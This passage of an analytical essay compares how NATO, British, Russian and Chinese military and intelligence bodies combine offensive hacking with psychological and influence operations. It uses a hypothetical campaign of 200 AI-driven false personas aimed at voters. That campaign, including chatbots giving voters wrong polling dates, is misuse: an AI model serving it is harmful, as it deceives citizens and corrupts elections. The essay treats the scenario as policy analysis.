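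A NATO member that offers a cyber effect keeps command of the people who produce it. The alliance's supreme commander can therefore request a result, such as a disabled propaganda server, but cannot give orders to the team that produces it. The Cyberspace Operations Centre, which coordinates NATO's cyber operations, advises the commander and fits the contribution into the wider plan. The North Atlantic Council, where member governments take decisions together, must generally have approved the operation already, and any exception needs its express approval.

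Secrecy is one likely reason for this design. NATO warns that disclosure can spoil future operations, and that an opponent who captures a cyber tool may re-engineer it and use it against others. A member would run both risks by handing its tools to a multinational headquarters, but it can keep its methods secret by supplying only the effect.

Members also differ over international law. Britain attached a reservation to the cyber manual because it does not accept that current law contains a specific rule of sovereignty that a cyber operation can break. Most allies think there is one, according to ComplexDiscovery, so an operation that Britain considers lawful could be a violation in another ally's view. Kasper and Veersalu counted 17 allies with national positions on how international law applies to cyber operations, ten more covered only by an EU declaration, and five with no published position.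 Because contributions are voluntary, each government can apply its own reading of international law and carry out only what its own law allows.

The United States added that its personnel would follow American joint doctrine wherever it differs from NATO doctrine. An American team that supplied a cyber effect to NATO would therefore follow its own rules and chain of approval.

The arrangement complicates any plan that combines hacking and persuasion. When a member assigns PSYOP troops to a NATO operation, they take direction from its headquarters, but the member can decline to supply the cyber effect, or supply it on its own timetable. NATO acknowledges that voluntary effects may create a coordination problem for the commander. But a standing NATO hacking force would need all 32 governments to agree on targets and methods, and to trust each other with their most closely guarded tools. Without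 voluntary contributions, the alliance would probably have no offensive cyber capability.

### Information threats and cognitive warfare

NATO has addressed AI-enabled persuasion more directly in policy than in these manuals. In its revised AI strategy of July 2024, NATO warned that AI-enabled information operations might affect elections, sow division and demoralise populations in wartime, but it did not make any command responsible for countering them.

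In October 2024 NATO published its approach to countering information threats, a term that covers disinformation and deliberate, coordinated manipulation. The approach includes understanding, preventing and containing these threats, and recovering from them. NATO supports its members in this work, but each government remains responsible for its own population. Military headquarters can therefore share analysis and correct false claims about the alliance, but a country whose voters are targeted by a campaign is primarily responsible for responding to it.

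NATO's Allied Command Transformation in Norfolk, Virginia, which develops ideas for future forces, has been working on a cognitive warfare concept. It defines cognitive warfare as activities, coordinated with a state's other instruments of power, that affect attitudes and behaviour by influencing, protecting or disrupting how individuals, groups or whole populations think.

The concept is broader than PSYOP in two ways. A PSYOP unit tries to change people's views by sending messages, but the concept also covers attempts to impair their judgment, for example by exhausting them with contradictory claims until they stop trying to tell which are true. It also includes protecting the thinking of one's own side. The 200 personas would easily fit the definition, whether they promoted a candidate or only made voters distrust every source.

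Critics can fairly object that the definition is so broad that it includes advertising, diplomacy and education as well as hostile manipulation, and that populations are not military formations for a general to defend. Supporters reply that adversaries already work across those boundaries, so a concept limited to military doctrine will miss much of what they do. Both points matter in deciding who should do the work, because the definition alone does not determine that.

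A concept also has less authority than a manual. Member governments agree to a manual, called an allied joint publication, through a standardisation agreement, and commanders then use it to train and plan. A concept explores what forces may need. *Allied Joint Publications (AJPs)*, the British government's list, included no manual on cognitive warfare when it was last updated. The 2023 information manual covers some of the same ground under the term "cognitive dimension", which NATO calls the decisive one for a lasting outcome.

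### What Britain adds to the NATO text

British forces group computer networks and the radio spectrum in a single "cyber and electromagnetic domain". In boxes added to NATO's information manual, the Ministry of Defence describes influence as a role of this domain, as it did in the *Cyber Primer*. The ministry lists four missions that serve influence: offensive cyber operations, "cyber information operations", counter-cyber work and electromagnetic attack. It says an offensive cyber operation may destroy hardware or alter websites and social media feeds, but its most important effect is on what people think and believe.

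This goes further than the American cyber manual, in which the Joint Chiefs treat cyberspace as a medium that PSYOP may use. In British doctrine, changing minds is one of the purposes of hacking. Information operations are still a separate activity, however. Planners are asked to coordinate them with offensive cyber operations "where conditions and classifications allow", which implies that secrecy will sometimes prevent coordination.

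The Joint Information Activities Group teaches British personnel information operations, PSYOP, audience analysis and media work. None of its five listed courses covers breaking into networks. The division of expertise that Lin described in the United States therefore also exists in British training, at least on the persuasion side.

The Chief of the Defence Staff, the professional head of the armed forces, issues a directive for every operation that involves British forces. It identifies the key audiences and the effects that commanders want to have on them, and British forces use it to integrate their efforts at the highest level. The Ministry of Defence says it provides only part of the country's cyber capability and is not responsible for defending all of British cyberspace.

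### The National Cyber Force and cognitive effect

The National Cyber Force, which the government announced in November 2020, conducts Britain's offensive cyber operations. It is a partnership between the Ministry of Defence and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, with staff from the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) and the government's defence laboratory, all under one commander. The defence secretary and the foreign secretary, who is responsible for GCHQ, are both accountable for what the force does.

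In *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023), Britain's National Cyber Force published an unusually open account of its methods. Under its "doctrine of cognitive effect", cyber operations aim to change how an adversary behaves by sowing distrust, lowering morale and weakening the adversary's ability to plan, and any damage to computers is a means to that end.

Suppose some of a terrorist group's messages arrive late and others never arrive. The members cannot tell whether the cause is a fault, a careless colleague or a foreign service, so they start to check everything twice, change systems and suspect each other. The technical interference may be slight and temporary, but the group loses more time to its own suspicion than to the missing messages. Because uncertainty can strengthen the effect, the force does not always want its targets to know that a cyber operation has taken place.

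In Glowing Symphony, American operators turned to psychological effects only after they controlled the Islamic State's accounts, whereas the British force presents cognitive effect as a general principle for choosing and designing operations.

The force also commits itself to operations that are accountable, precise and calibrated, meaning that someone answers for them, they hit the intended target and their effects stay within intended limits. A conversational AI system would be hard to reconcile with precision and calibration, because nobody can know in advance exactly what it will write to a particular person, and that person may share the reply with others. Operators could lower the risk by restricting topics, recipients and conversation length, but each restriction would also reduce the scale that makes such a system attractive.

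### 77th Brigade and the Cyber and Electromagnetic Command

The Army has its own influence specialists in 77th Brigade. It formed the brigade in 2015 from units that worked on PSYOP, media and the stabilisation of war-torn areas, and staffed it with regular soldiers and reservists. The brigade analyses audiences, makes and distributes digital content, and counters hostile information. Its work resembles that of an American PSYOP group, with some public affairs and civil affairs.

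Its best-known task was at home. In April 2020 General Nick Carter, then Chief of the Defence Staff, told a Downing Street press conference that the brigade was helping the Cabinet Office to quash rumours and counter disinformation about the coronavirus. Civil liberties campaigners later criticised its part in the pandemic, objecting to soldiers looking at what British people wrote online. The episode suggests that soldiers may take on domestic defence when ministers ask, and that the legitimacy of doing so is easily questioned even when the aim is modest.

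The Cyber and Electromagnetic Command came out of the Strategic Defence Review of June 2025. Ministers announced that it would lead defensive cyber operations and coordinate offensive capabilities with the National Cyber Force. They placed it under Strategic Command, the headquarters for capabilities that all three services share. Strategic Command became Cyber and Specialist Operations Command later that year. The Cyber and Electromagnetic Command did not absorb the National Cyber Force, and the Army kept 77th Brigade.

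| Body | Who is above it | Main task | Connection with persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Cyber Force | Defence and foreign secretaries, through a partnership with GCHQ | Offensive cyber operations | Seeks to change how adversaries think and act |
| 77th Brigade | The Army | Audience analysis, content, countering hostile information | Persuasion is its main business |
| Cyber and Electromagnetic Command | Cyber and Specialist Operations Command | Defending military networks; coordinating cyber and electromagnetic work | Coordinates a domain that has influence as one of its roles |

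Some British influence work happens outside these bodies. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Defence Intelligence, the ministry's analytical arm, began publishing daily assessments that exposed Russian failures and pre-empted false claims. The British edition of the information manual presents these assessments, which required no hacking or false identities, as a model of agile use of information.

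### One force, or another seam?

The argument that Britain has combined hacking with psychological influence starts with the National Cyber Force's aim of producing distrust within particular networks of people. Its operators must understand both the people and their computers. The force helps by putting intelligence officers who know the targets under the same commander as the technical staff. An American planner would have to assemble the same mix from separate commands, each with its own approvals. Britain also lets the operators who break into systems pursue a psychological purpose from the start, so they don't have to hand over the operation partway through.

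The opposing argument is that Britain has only moved the division of responsibility, which now falls between the force and the Army. The examples of cognitive effect mostly concern adversaries, such as terrorists, criminals and hostile states, whose systems the force can reach. Several million voters or refugees are a different kind of audience, and the brigade specialises in studying such audiences and writing material for them. The brigade and the force have separate superiors, and much of what the force does is too secret to share widely. A brigade officer who plans a public message may not know that the force is already working on the same people.

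The first argument is convincing for small covert operations against identified opponents, because the organisation with access to a target's systems also has the best source of knowledge about the target's fears. It is much weaker for mass persuasion, which depends on language, culture and long study of ordinary people, skills that the idea of cognitive effect does not provide.

AI could make a technical force and the brigade less dependent on each other for some of those skills. With a good language model, a technical force could produce fluent messages for large foreign audiences without borrowing soldiers from the brigade, and the brigade could hold thousands of conversations without help from the hackers. Each body could then run personas alone, duplicating the other's work. The Cyber and Electromagnetic Command could spot a clash if both bodies told it what they were doing, but it coordinates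 cyber and electromagnetic work, so it may never hear about a persona that posts through an ordinary account.

The British term "cyber information operations" covers both cyber and information operations. The Ministry of Defence's text boxes list these operations as a mission that serves influence but do not explain which body conducts them.

### The persona campaign under NATO and British rules

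If a NATO headquarters ran the 200 personas against a foreign population, the first question would be whether a post is a cyber operation. NATO defines a cyber operation as an action "in or through cyberspace" that creates effects for a commander or preserves friendly freedom of action there. A persuasive post could fit the first part of this definition. The campaign would then be offensive, and a member state would have to volunteer to conduct it.

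NATO's other statements suggest the opposite. NATO holds that every cyber operation works on the "logical layer", meaning code and data, and that PSYOP may use cyberspace as a medium. On this reading, staff who log in with their own passwords and post normally are conducting PSYOP, and a NATO commander could direct them. This interpretation is more sensible, because the wider one would make every press office e-mail a cyber operation. But NATO counts social media accounts as part of cyberspace, in what it calls the "cyber-persona layer", so a cautious legal adviser could still ask for a volunteer.

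| Step | NATO operation | British national operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Acquiring accounts and servers | PSYOP staff, if ordinary registration is not a cyber operation | 77th Brigade or the National Cyber Force |
| 2. Stealing private documents | A volunteering member | National Cyber Force |
| 3. Generating messages | PSYOP staff, within the agreed narrative | 77th Brigade for broad audiences; the force for selected adversaries |
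| 4. Holding conversations | PSYOP staff, for approved audiences | Contested between the brigade and the force |
| 5. Measuring the result | Information operations staff | Whichever body ran the conversations |

The stolen documents present no such difficulty, because NATO lists "exfiltrate", meaning to take information through unauthorised access, among the effects of cyber operations. A member would supply the documents and decide how much to reveal about where they came from. The PSYOP staff might receive a summary with too little detail to base a conversation on.

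False identities cause more trouble in steps three and four. NATO wants every action, image and word to support one narrative, and warns that adversaries exploit gaps between what the alliance does, shows and says. Two hundred invented citizens with different opinions would create such a gap if anyone exposed them. The campaign also doesn't fit NATO's account of deception, which aims to mislead a particular adversary decision-maker, not voters. A commander would therefore have to justify the personas as PSYOP, and the 2014 manual that governs PSYOP was written too early to cover software that can reply to its audience.

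The law would constrain the campaign less than the doctrine would. NATO states that cyber operations intended merely to spread information would generally not amount to a use of force, although they may break international law in other ways. According to ComplexDiscovery, the allies agree that one such violation is coercive interference in another state's protected affairs, and they often cite tampering with electoral processes as an example. A chatbot that gives voters the wrong polling date comes much closer to coercion than one that argues with them, which is not obviously coercive.

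In a British national operation, the theft would again be simple to assign, because the National Cyber Force handles offensive cyber work. The conversations would be harder to assign, because the brigade has the audience analysts and the force has the covert experience. Ministers would have to choose one or order them to work together. If the force ran the whole campaign, one commander could oversee all five steps, which no American commander below the defense secretary could do across several regions. But the people with the best training in mass audiences would be outside that commander's chain of command.

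If instead a hostile state ran the personas against British voters, each body would have a plausible reason to leave most of the campaign alone. The Cyber and Electromagnetic Command would find no intrusion into military networks. The National Cyber Force could act against the foreign staff, and it lists making it harder for states to spread disinformation among the uses of cognitive effect. It might leave the operators unsure whether their accounts still worked or who was watching them. That might slow the campaign for longer than an attack on its servers, but it would not warn voters.

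77th Brigade has the skills to recognise the personas and draft a public warning. But after the criticism of its pandemic work, ministers would have good reason to keep soldiers away from an election, and civilian bodies would take over the task. NATO's information operations staff could study the campaign and help rebut any of its claims about the alliance, but the British government would still be responsible for warning voters.

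## How Russian doctrine joins hacking and persuasion, and which services do the work

Russian military writers start with a single concept that covers both hacking and persuasion, *informatsionnoe protivoborstvo*, usually translated as "information confrontation", whereas American, British and NATO planners start with separate specialities and write doctrine to bring them together. In information confrontation, each state tries to damage or shape the other's information, and the decisions and beliefs that depend on it, while protecting its own. This goes on in peacetime as well as in war, and the targets include both a power company's computers and voters' trust in elections.

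### Two halves of one contest

The information-technical half covers operations on machines and signals, such as hacking, jamming and defending networks. The information-psychological half covers effects on people, through propaganda, rumour, deception or threats.

An attack on Ukraine in January 2022 combined hacking and persuasion. American prosecutors alleged in a September 2024 indictment that officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, destroyed data on Ukrainian government computers, stole citizens' records and left a message on government websites telling Ukrainians to "be afraid and expect the worst". The full-scale invasion began six weeks after the attack. In Russian terms, the destruction was information-technical and the message information-psychological, while the theft made the threat believable. American forces would have needed a cyber mission order to destroy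 the data and PSYOP approval to post the message.

Russia's habit of treating hacking and persuasion together owes much to the first Chechen war of 1994 to 1996. Independent and foreign reporters exposed military failures and civilian deaths, and many Russian officials concluded that they had lost an information war despite having far more firepower. Kamusella (2026), in *The Doctrine of Information Security of the Russian Federation*, argues that this experience led Russia to treat the security of military operations and control over what the public hears at home as one problem, while liberal democracies often keep them apart.

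### What the official texts commit Russia to

Russia's Defence Ministry set out its view of military work in the information space in *Conceptual Views Regarding the Activities of the Armed Forces*. Keir Giles, a British specialist on the Russian military, dates its release to 22 December 2011 and calls it a "military cyber proto-doctrine" in *Russia's Public Stance On Cyber Information Warfare* (2012). The ministry's definition of information war covers both hacking and persuasion. It describes a confrontation between states that includes damaging critical information systems, undermining the political and social order, and "massive brainwashing of the population" to destabilise a country or coerce its government.

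The ministry's instructions to its own forces are less unified. They list intelligence, deception, electronic warfare, communications, command and control, the information work of commanders, and the defence of Russian systems. Each component has its own task and methods, and commanders at each level plan for their own troops under a common concept. The ministry also has to coordinate with other federal bodies. This arrangement resembles American planning in the five-pillar period. The list omits offensive hacking and PSYOP because the ministry presents its forces as containing and resolving conflicts that others start.

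The ministry also accepts a legal limit on operations abroad in the information space. Like other uses of the armed forces abroad, they require a presidential decision based on a resolution of the upper house of parliament. No such public resolution accompanied the GRU's interference in the 2016 American election, so the ministry's text is a poor guide to what the services do.

President Vladimir Putin approved the current *Doctrine of Information Security of the Russian Federation* (2016) on 5 December 2016. Its list of forces to upgrade includes the "forces and means of information confrontation", but that phrase is not among the eight terms it defines. The doctrine puts the psychological and technical sides of this confrontation under different headings. Countering information-psychological actions is a defence task, while protecting critical infrastructure against information-technical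 effects comes under state and public security, as does neutralising influence that erodes "traditional moral and spiritual values".

Responsibility is also spread widely. The president determines the structure of the system, and its named participants include parliament, the government, the Security Council (a body of senior officials that the president chairs), the central bank, regional authorities and the courts. The intelligence services appear only as "federal executive bodies".

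The 2016 doctrine is defensive in tone. Pynnöniemi, of the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, compares its picture of Russia to a besieged fortress. The Foreign Policy Concept of the same year states Russia's ambitions abroad more clearly. Kamusella notes that it called for effective means of influencing foreign public opinion. He also warns that such a doctrine is not an operational order, so a campaign may fit it without having been carried out because of it.

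Russia is drafting a replacement for its 2016 information doctrine. Dmitry Gribkov, an aide to the Security Council's secretary, told the Infoforum-2026 conference that the draft makes stronger sovereignty the purpose of information security. He defined sovereignty as a state's ability to build, run and use its own information infrastructure and resources, the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua reported. He also described Western mobile devices, email services and the Starlink satellite network as tools of "destructive information-technical influence", according to the Robert Lansing Institute's *Russia's digital sovereignty doctrine*. Kamusella still treated the 2016 text as the formal doctrine in August 2026. In November the Security Council said that a new edition of the National Security Strategy, on which the information doctrine builds, would follow in 2027, according to RIA Novosti's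 *Security Council on the New Edition of the Security Strategy* (2026), so a doctrine signed before then might soon need revision.

### Military intelligence

The GRU has the best-documented record of both hacking and persuasion. In July 2018 American prosecutors charged twelve of its officers over the 2016 election. They alleged that one GRU unit, 26165, broke into the Democratic Party's networks, and that another, 74455, helped to publish the stolen documents through two invented identities, promoted the releases and ran social media accounts attacking Hillary Clinton.

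The same unit may do both hacking and persuasion. In 2020 prosecutors charged officers of Unit 74455, which had run the false accounts, with destructive attacks, including the NotPetya malware attack, and with defacing Georgian websites. The officers charged over the January 2022 attack on Ukraine belonged to a third unit, 29155, which Western governments had previously linked to sabotage and assassination.

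The GRU also has a specialised psychological unit. Journalists and researchers usually identify it as Unit 54777 and describe it as an heir to the Soviet army's propaganda specialists. In April 2021 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on InfoRos, a company that calls itself a news agency, and said the company was run mainly by the GRU's 72nd Main Intelligence Information Center. Researchers take this centre to be Unit 54777.

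It is unclear whether Russia's information operations troops are a command or a label for units that already existed. Sergei Shoigu, then defence minister, told parliament in February 2017 that Russia had created such troops and that they were far more effective than its earlier counter-propaganda organisation. He gave no size, commander or structure. In 2021 the US Treasury described the 72nd centre as part of these troops and said that they conducted cyber espionage, influence and offensive cyber operations. If that is right, Russia has a military formation that does the work of Cyber Command and much of the work of American PSYOP groups. But the Treasury published no evidence, and prosecutors have identified the GRU's hackers by their own unit numbers.

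### The FSB, the SVR and the Presidential Administration

The FSB, the domestic security service, also works abroad. American prosecutors have charged officers from two of its centres with hacking, including intrusions into energy companies. In 2023 they charged two other FSB officers with secretly funding and directing political groups in the United States. In December 2017 Putin made the FSB responsible for Russia's national system for preventing attacks on information resources, the radio station Govorit Moskva reported.

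The SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, is best known for espionage. In April 2021 the United States blamed it for the SolarWinds intrusion, in which hackers reached government agencies through a software company's updates. On the same day, the Treasury said the SVR directed an online journal, the Strategic Culture Foundation.

The Presidential Administration, Putin's executive office, supervises much of the political messaging but has no publicly known hacking unit. Its officials guide state media and, according to American sanctions and court papers, direct private contractors such as the Social Design Agency, which ran the Doppelganger campaign of cloned news sites.

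| Body | Hacking | Persuasion | Public basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | Units 26165, 74455 and 29155 | False personas; front news sites | Indictments for hacking and the 2016 personas; sanctions for the sites; researchers' inference for the number 54777 |
| FSB | Two centres | Political groups abroad; websites that take its instructions | Indictments; sanctions for the websites |
| SVR | SolarWinds | An online journal | An American government statement; sanctions |
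| Presidential Administration | None publicly known | State media; contractors | Sanctions and court papers |

These kinds of evidence differ in strength. An indictment lists names, dates and technical traces, and prosecutors have to persuade a grand jury. It is still an allegation, and a trial is unlikely because the accused officers live in Russia. Sanctions require less proof, and the notice often gives only a sentence of explanation. Researchers' inferences about Unit 54777 rely on leaked papers, corporate records and intelligence officials who spoke to journalists. Several independent accounts agree that the unit exists and specialises in psychological work, but its size and place in the chain of command are much less certain.

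### Does Russia have no seam?

Western officials often describe Russia as unusually good at combining its tools. In her statement on Cyber Command's posture (2026), Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's assistant secretary for cyber policy, told Congress that Russia was "adept at integrating its digital capabilities with military operations". She was describing cooperation between hackers and the rest of the state, which does not show that hackers and persuaders cooperate.

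The American staff monograph *Limits of Decentralization* (Min 2018) makes the fuller case. Ryan Min, then a US Army major, distinguishes between the content of information and the conduit that carries it. He argues that the United States built a powerful command for the conduit and none for content. Russian theorists also separate the two for analysis, he writes, but Russian forces recombine them in action and give priority to content. He recommends that the United States give information officers command authority over all the related capabilities, and either widen Cyber Command's mission or create a new combatant command for content.

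His evidence is stronger on Russian theory than on how Russia organises its information forces. He acknowledges that details of the organisation are limited, and he relies mainly on two examples. One is state media, especially the broadcaster RT, which changed its war reporting after Russia's poor showing in the 2008 war with Georgia. This shows control over broadcasters that the American government does not have over private ones and could not lawfully acquire.

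Min's second example is the special operations command that the Defence Ministry created in 2013. He says it was created because special forces were scattered across the country and across the GRU, FSB and SVR, with poor communication between them. Min points out that Russian special operations and military intelligence hold the authority for deception within their own chain of command, so they need not ask a separate intelligence agency. This is an advantage over the American system, but it speeds up work only inside one organisation and does not connect the GRU to the FSB.

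He also attributes the 2007 attacks that overwhelmed Estonian websites to Russian military forces, although no public evidence links the attacks to the armed forces. If volunteers or criminals carried them out, as many researchers think, they are better evidence of outsourcing than of central command.

There is also evidence that the Russian services compete and duplicate each other's work. When the security firm CrowdStrike examined the Democratic Party's network in 2016, it found two Russian groups inside, which the American government later linked to the GRU and the SVR. They had separately broken into the same systems and stolen the same passwords, and CrowdStrike saw no sign that either knew about the other. Only the GRU published what it took. The historian Mark Galeotti argued in *Putin's Hydra* (2016) that the services have overlapping tasks and compete for the president's favour,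 which would explain why both agencies broke into the same network.

Outsourcing has caused a different kind of trouble, because a contractor who could reach millions of people for the state used the same skills against its Defence Ministry. Yevgeny Prigozhin, who owned the mercenary company Wagner, also financed the Internet Research Agency, which American prosecutors charged in 2018 with running false American personas. During the war in Ukraine he used his large online following to attack Shoigu and the chief of the General Staff, and in June 2023 he led a mutiny against them. His media group closed within days.

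David Cowan, a retired American officer who commanded a PSYOP training battalion until 2025, makes nearly the opposite argument to Min's. In one sentence of *Reorganization Is Not Transformation* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), he writes that Russia shows how a "stove-piped military staff" fails to turn advantages in information warfare into battlefield results. His most detailed example involving Russia is a Ukrainian deception in 2022, when Ukrainian commanders let the press see preparations for an offensive towards Kherson, Russia moved its reserves south, and Ukraine then broke through in Kharkiv and retook thousands of square kilometres.

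The Kharkiv case shows that Russian commanders misread the information they had, but not that separate staffs were to blame, since a single well-integrated staff can also believe a good deception. Kamusella attributes Russia's disappointing cyber and information campaigns in Ukraine to how quickly Ukrainian institutions, private companies and allies adapted. Sutton likewise credits Ukrainian defences, with American and private support, for blunting some of the most destructive attacks. Each explanation can hold for different failures, but there is better evidence that Russia faced strong opponents than that its separate staffs caused the failures.

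Min and Cowan are partly talking about different levels. Min describes theory, state media and authority within a service, while Cowan describes the staffs that turn information into military movement. Russia can be more unified than the United States at Min's level and no better at Cowan's. *Russia's armed forces on the information war front* (2016), from the Polish think tank OSW, describes a military strategy with several fronts, including the information-psychological front and cyberspace. So even in an account sympathetic to the idea of Russian unity, different people may be working on different fronts.

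The claim that Russia has no seam between hacking and persuasion is therefore right within each main service, which can do both without help from a separate command. But there are boundaries between the services, and only the president and his staff have authority over all of them. Min quotes Putin as saying that the advantage of the Crimean operation in 2014 was that "I managed this personally". That can work for one operation of the highest priority, but a president cannot settle disputes between the services over every set of false accounts.

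Duplication may also harm Russia less than it would harm a NATO government. If three agencies run competing campaigns, one may succeed, and exposing another leaves the rest intact. Russia's leaders also face few consequences at home when their campaigns contradict each other. But rival agencies may expose each other's sources, and contractors have reasons to exaggerate their results to the officials who pay them.

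### AI in Russian military writing and law

Recent Russian writing is more about protecting Russian minds from AI than about using it on foreign ones. In Small Wars Journal's *For Russia, AI and "Traditional Values" are Part of the Same Security Logic* (2026), the analyst Anna Varfolomeeva connects a March 2026 proposal to restrict foreign systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to articles in *Voennaya Mysl* (Military Thought), the Defence Ministry's main journal. Those articles discuss the "mental sphere", where people form their values and sense of belonging. In one, three serving officers wrote that cognitive warfare aims at "undermining trust in any social processes, phenomena, and state institutions". Another treated shaping future officers' worldview as protection against such attacks.

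None of the passages Varfolomeeva quotes from the 2023 articles describes a commander using a language model. The articles are good evidence that officers regard shared beliefs as a military target, but weaker evidence of what they plan to do with AI. Varfolomeeva remarks that Russian generals wrote their doctrine before large language models existed. That is true of the 2014 military doctrine she discusses, but ChatGPT was already public when the articles appeared.

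State policy in 2026 has followed the defensive line. On 10 July Putin and the Security Council's permanent members discussed threats from new information technologies, according to *Putin Discussed Russia's Information Security with Security Council Members* (2026), a report from the Defence Ministry's television channel, Zvezda. A federal law of 26 July created legal categories for "sovereign" and "national" AI models. Kamusella writes that the law links these models to security and traditional values and lets the government require their use for some purposes. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine, a wartime opponent, says in *The kremlin Is Preparing a New Doctrine of Digital Control* (2026) that the draft information doctrine would also extend state oversight to AI.

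Varfolomeeva argues that restrictions at home and influence abroad form one design. Her example of influence abroad is a network linked to Rybar, a pro-Kremlin military blogging operation. OpenAI found that the network had used ChatGPT to write posts in Russian, English and Spanish. She leaves open whether a central authority coordinates the two or whether institutions with the same outlook arrive at matching policies. The second possibility fits the record of competing services better. It also fits the use of ChatGPT by a blogger's network with no published military order behind it.

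### Two hundred personas run from Moscow

Almost any of the four bodies could run the 200 personas against voters in a NATO country. The GRU could do all five steps itself, and the FSB probably could too. The SVR has the access and could supply documents, but a conspicuous campaign would put its espionage at risk. The Presidential Administration could hire a contractor for everything except the theft. In July 2024 the Justice Department described a similar joint effort, an AI-assisted network of false accounts that an editor at RT had helped to develop and an FSB officer's organisation had run, with the Presidential Administration's approval and money.

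AI software would give the services one less reason to cooperate, because none would need another's writers or linguists. Two services might then approach the same voters with different stories. No public text makes any official responsible for preventing this, although the president has general power over the structure of the system.

If foreign personas targeted Russian voters instead, the FSB and the civilian regulators would have a clear mandate, since Russian doctrine treats the public's beliefs as something for the state to secure. Roskomnadzor, the media and internet regulator, can block a platform, though this would remove everyone else who posts there along with the personas. Odessa Journal's *Foreign Intelligence Service*, which relays Ukrainian intelligence, reports that since March 2026 Roskomnadzor has also been able to join the FSB and the digital ministry in an interagency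 commission that controls the network centrally when they see a threat to its stability. Few of these powers would be lawful in the United States, and Kamusella records how the Russian state uses them to censor its own citizens.

Finding false personas on a platform that stays open would be harder, and would depend on companies sharing data with the security services. In October 2026 Putin called for closer coordination between those services and telecoms, financial and internet companies, according to Latukhina's *Putin: Cyberthreats Are Reaching a New Level* (2026). He was talking about cyberattacks on the economy and public services, but investigators would need the same companies' help to find false accounts.

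## How Chinese doctrine joins cyber and psychological warfare after the 2024 reorganisation

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), kept their hackers and propagandists in separate departments until the end of 2015. Xi Jinping then put them into one force, which he dissolved in April 2024. The hackers and psychological warfare units appear to have stayed together in one of its successors, the Cyberspace Force. But the Communist Party, the police, the intelligence service and the companies they hire do much of China's persuasion abroad, and the Cyberspace Force does not command them.

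### The three warfares

The PLA belongs to the party rather than the state, and political officers serve beside its commanders. These officers maintain loyalty and morale in the ranks and try to undermine both among opponents. In December 2003 the Central Military Commission added the "three warfares" to its regulations on political work, according to a 2025 article in the Taiwanese navy's academic journal. Public opinion warfare uses the media to win support at home and abroad. Psychological warfare tries to weaken an opponent's will to fight. Legal warfare uses laws, legal claims and prosecutions to make China's position look lawful and its opponent's look criminal.

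The political officers had a base for this work in Fuzhou, on the coast facing Taiwan. The formal name of Base 311 (cover number Unit 61716) included all three warfares, and the base seemingly oversaw at least six regiments, according to the Global Taiwan Institute's *The Role of PLA Base 311 in Political Warfare against Taiwan* (2017). The Taipei Times (2011) reported that the base also took over Voice of the Straits, a radio station that had broadcast propaganda to Taiwan since the 1950s.

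The General Staff's Third Department handled electronic intelligence and reconnaissance of foreign networks, while its Fourth Department handled jamming and cyberattacks, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *A Disturbance in the Force*. The navy, the air force and the regional commands also had hackers. Each of these organisations looked for software flaws and built its own tools, according to Costello's *The Cyberspace Force* (2025). A planner who wanted to frighten a Taiwanese garrison with data stolen from its computers needed help from both the General Staff and the political officers, and only the high command had authority over both.

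### One force, from 2015 to 2024

The PLA created the Strategic Support Force on 31 December 2015, mainly by transferring existing units, as the Taiwanese researcher Chai explains in *A Study of Organizational Structure and Missions for PLA Strategic Support Force* (2023). One half took over space operations. The other half, the Network Systems Department, received the Third and Fourth Departments and Base 311, which put hackers, jammers and psychological warfare specialists under a common commander below the Central Military Commission. The United States has not had such a commander since Cyber Command was created.

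The PLA's reform joined hacking with psychological warfare but separated psychological warfare from public opinion warfare, another of the "three warfares". According to the Taiwanese navy's journal, Base 311 kept psychological warfare, while public opinion warfare went to two bureaus of the Political Work Department, the successor to the political officers' old headquarters. The distinction is hard to apply online, where one false post can both frighten soldiers and turn the public against its government.

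China's defence ministry said the 2024 dissolution of the Strategic Support Force was part of an effort to optimise the structure of the armed forces, according to *PLA UPDATE* (2024), a newsletter from the American research organisation CNA. John Costello and Joe McReynolds, whose *China's Strategic Support Force* (2018) was the standard early study, suggested that the force may have been a temporary home for young cyber and space units, and that corruption may have hastened its end. In *A New Step in China's Military Reform*, Wuthnow (2025) doubts both explanations because Xi's remarks at the founding implied that he expected the force to last, its commander reappeared after a long absence without facing charges, and the Rocket Force survived worse scandals.

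Wuthnow thinks the Strategic Support Force had become a bureaucratic nuisance because its space and cyber units went on doing the same work in the same places with little coordination. He also argues that the extra headquarters made it harder for Xi to see what they were doing. His argument is persuasive about space and cyber, which use different technologies, but it does not show that hackers and psychological warfare units failed to cooperate, because both were in the same half of the force.

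### What the Cyberspace Force kept

Three forces now report directly to the Central Military Commission. The Aerospace Force has the satellites and the means to attack other countries' satellites. The Information Support Force runs and defends the PLA's networks. The Cyberspace Force retains cyber, electronic and psychological warfare, along with technical reconnaissance and influence operations, according to the US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025).

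The PLA has therefore separated network attack from network defence but kept attack together with persuasion. The United States gives both attack and defence to Cyber Command.

Costello's account of how the Cyberspace Force is organised, the most detailed published, draws on thousands of recruitment notices, procurement papers and similar sources. Five regional bases collect technical intelligence, roughly one for each of the PLA's regional theatre commands. A sixth, the Cyberspace Operations Base in Beijing, has national responsibility for cyber offence, electronic warfare, psychological warfare and security research. Costello says this concentration led units that used to develop their own tools to share them, and replaced the "smash and grab" hacking of earlier years with more disciplined work.

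Costello gives unit numbers and addresses for the base's hackers, jammers and researchers but none for its psychological warfare component, so his evidence for that component is much weaker.

### Where is Base 311 now?

Public sources do not establish which organisation Base 311 belongs to today. Before 2016 it belonged to the political officers. Several accounts place it in the Network Systems Department afterwards, although the Jamestown Foundation says only that the department "reportedly" inherited it. The Cipher Brief's *China's Information Operations Are Heating Up* cites a RAND study that also put it there. The Taiwanese analyst Wu Tsung-han calls it the only publicly known unit devoted to waging the three warfares against Taiwan, so its place in the command structure matters more than an ordinary regiment's.

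The best evidence since the dissolution is indirect. The Pentagon states that the Cyberspace Force kept psychological operations, which implies that Base 311 moved with them, but it does not specify where the unit now belongs. Costello's list of the sources of the Cyberspace Operations Base's units includes the two General Staff departments, the armed services and the old military regions, but not the political department that once ran Base 311. He never mentions Base 311 itself.

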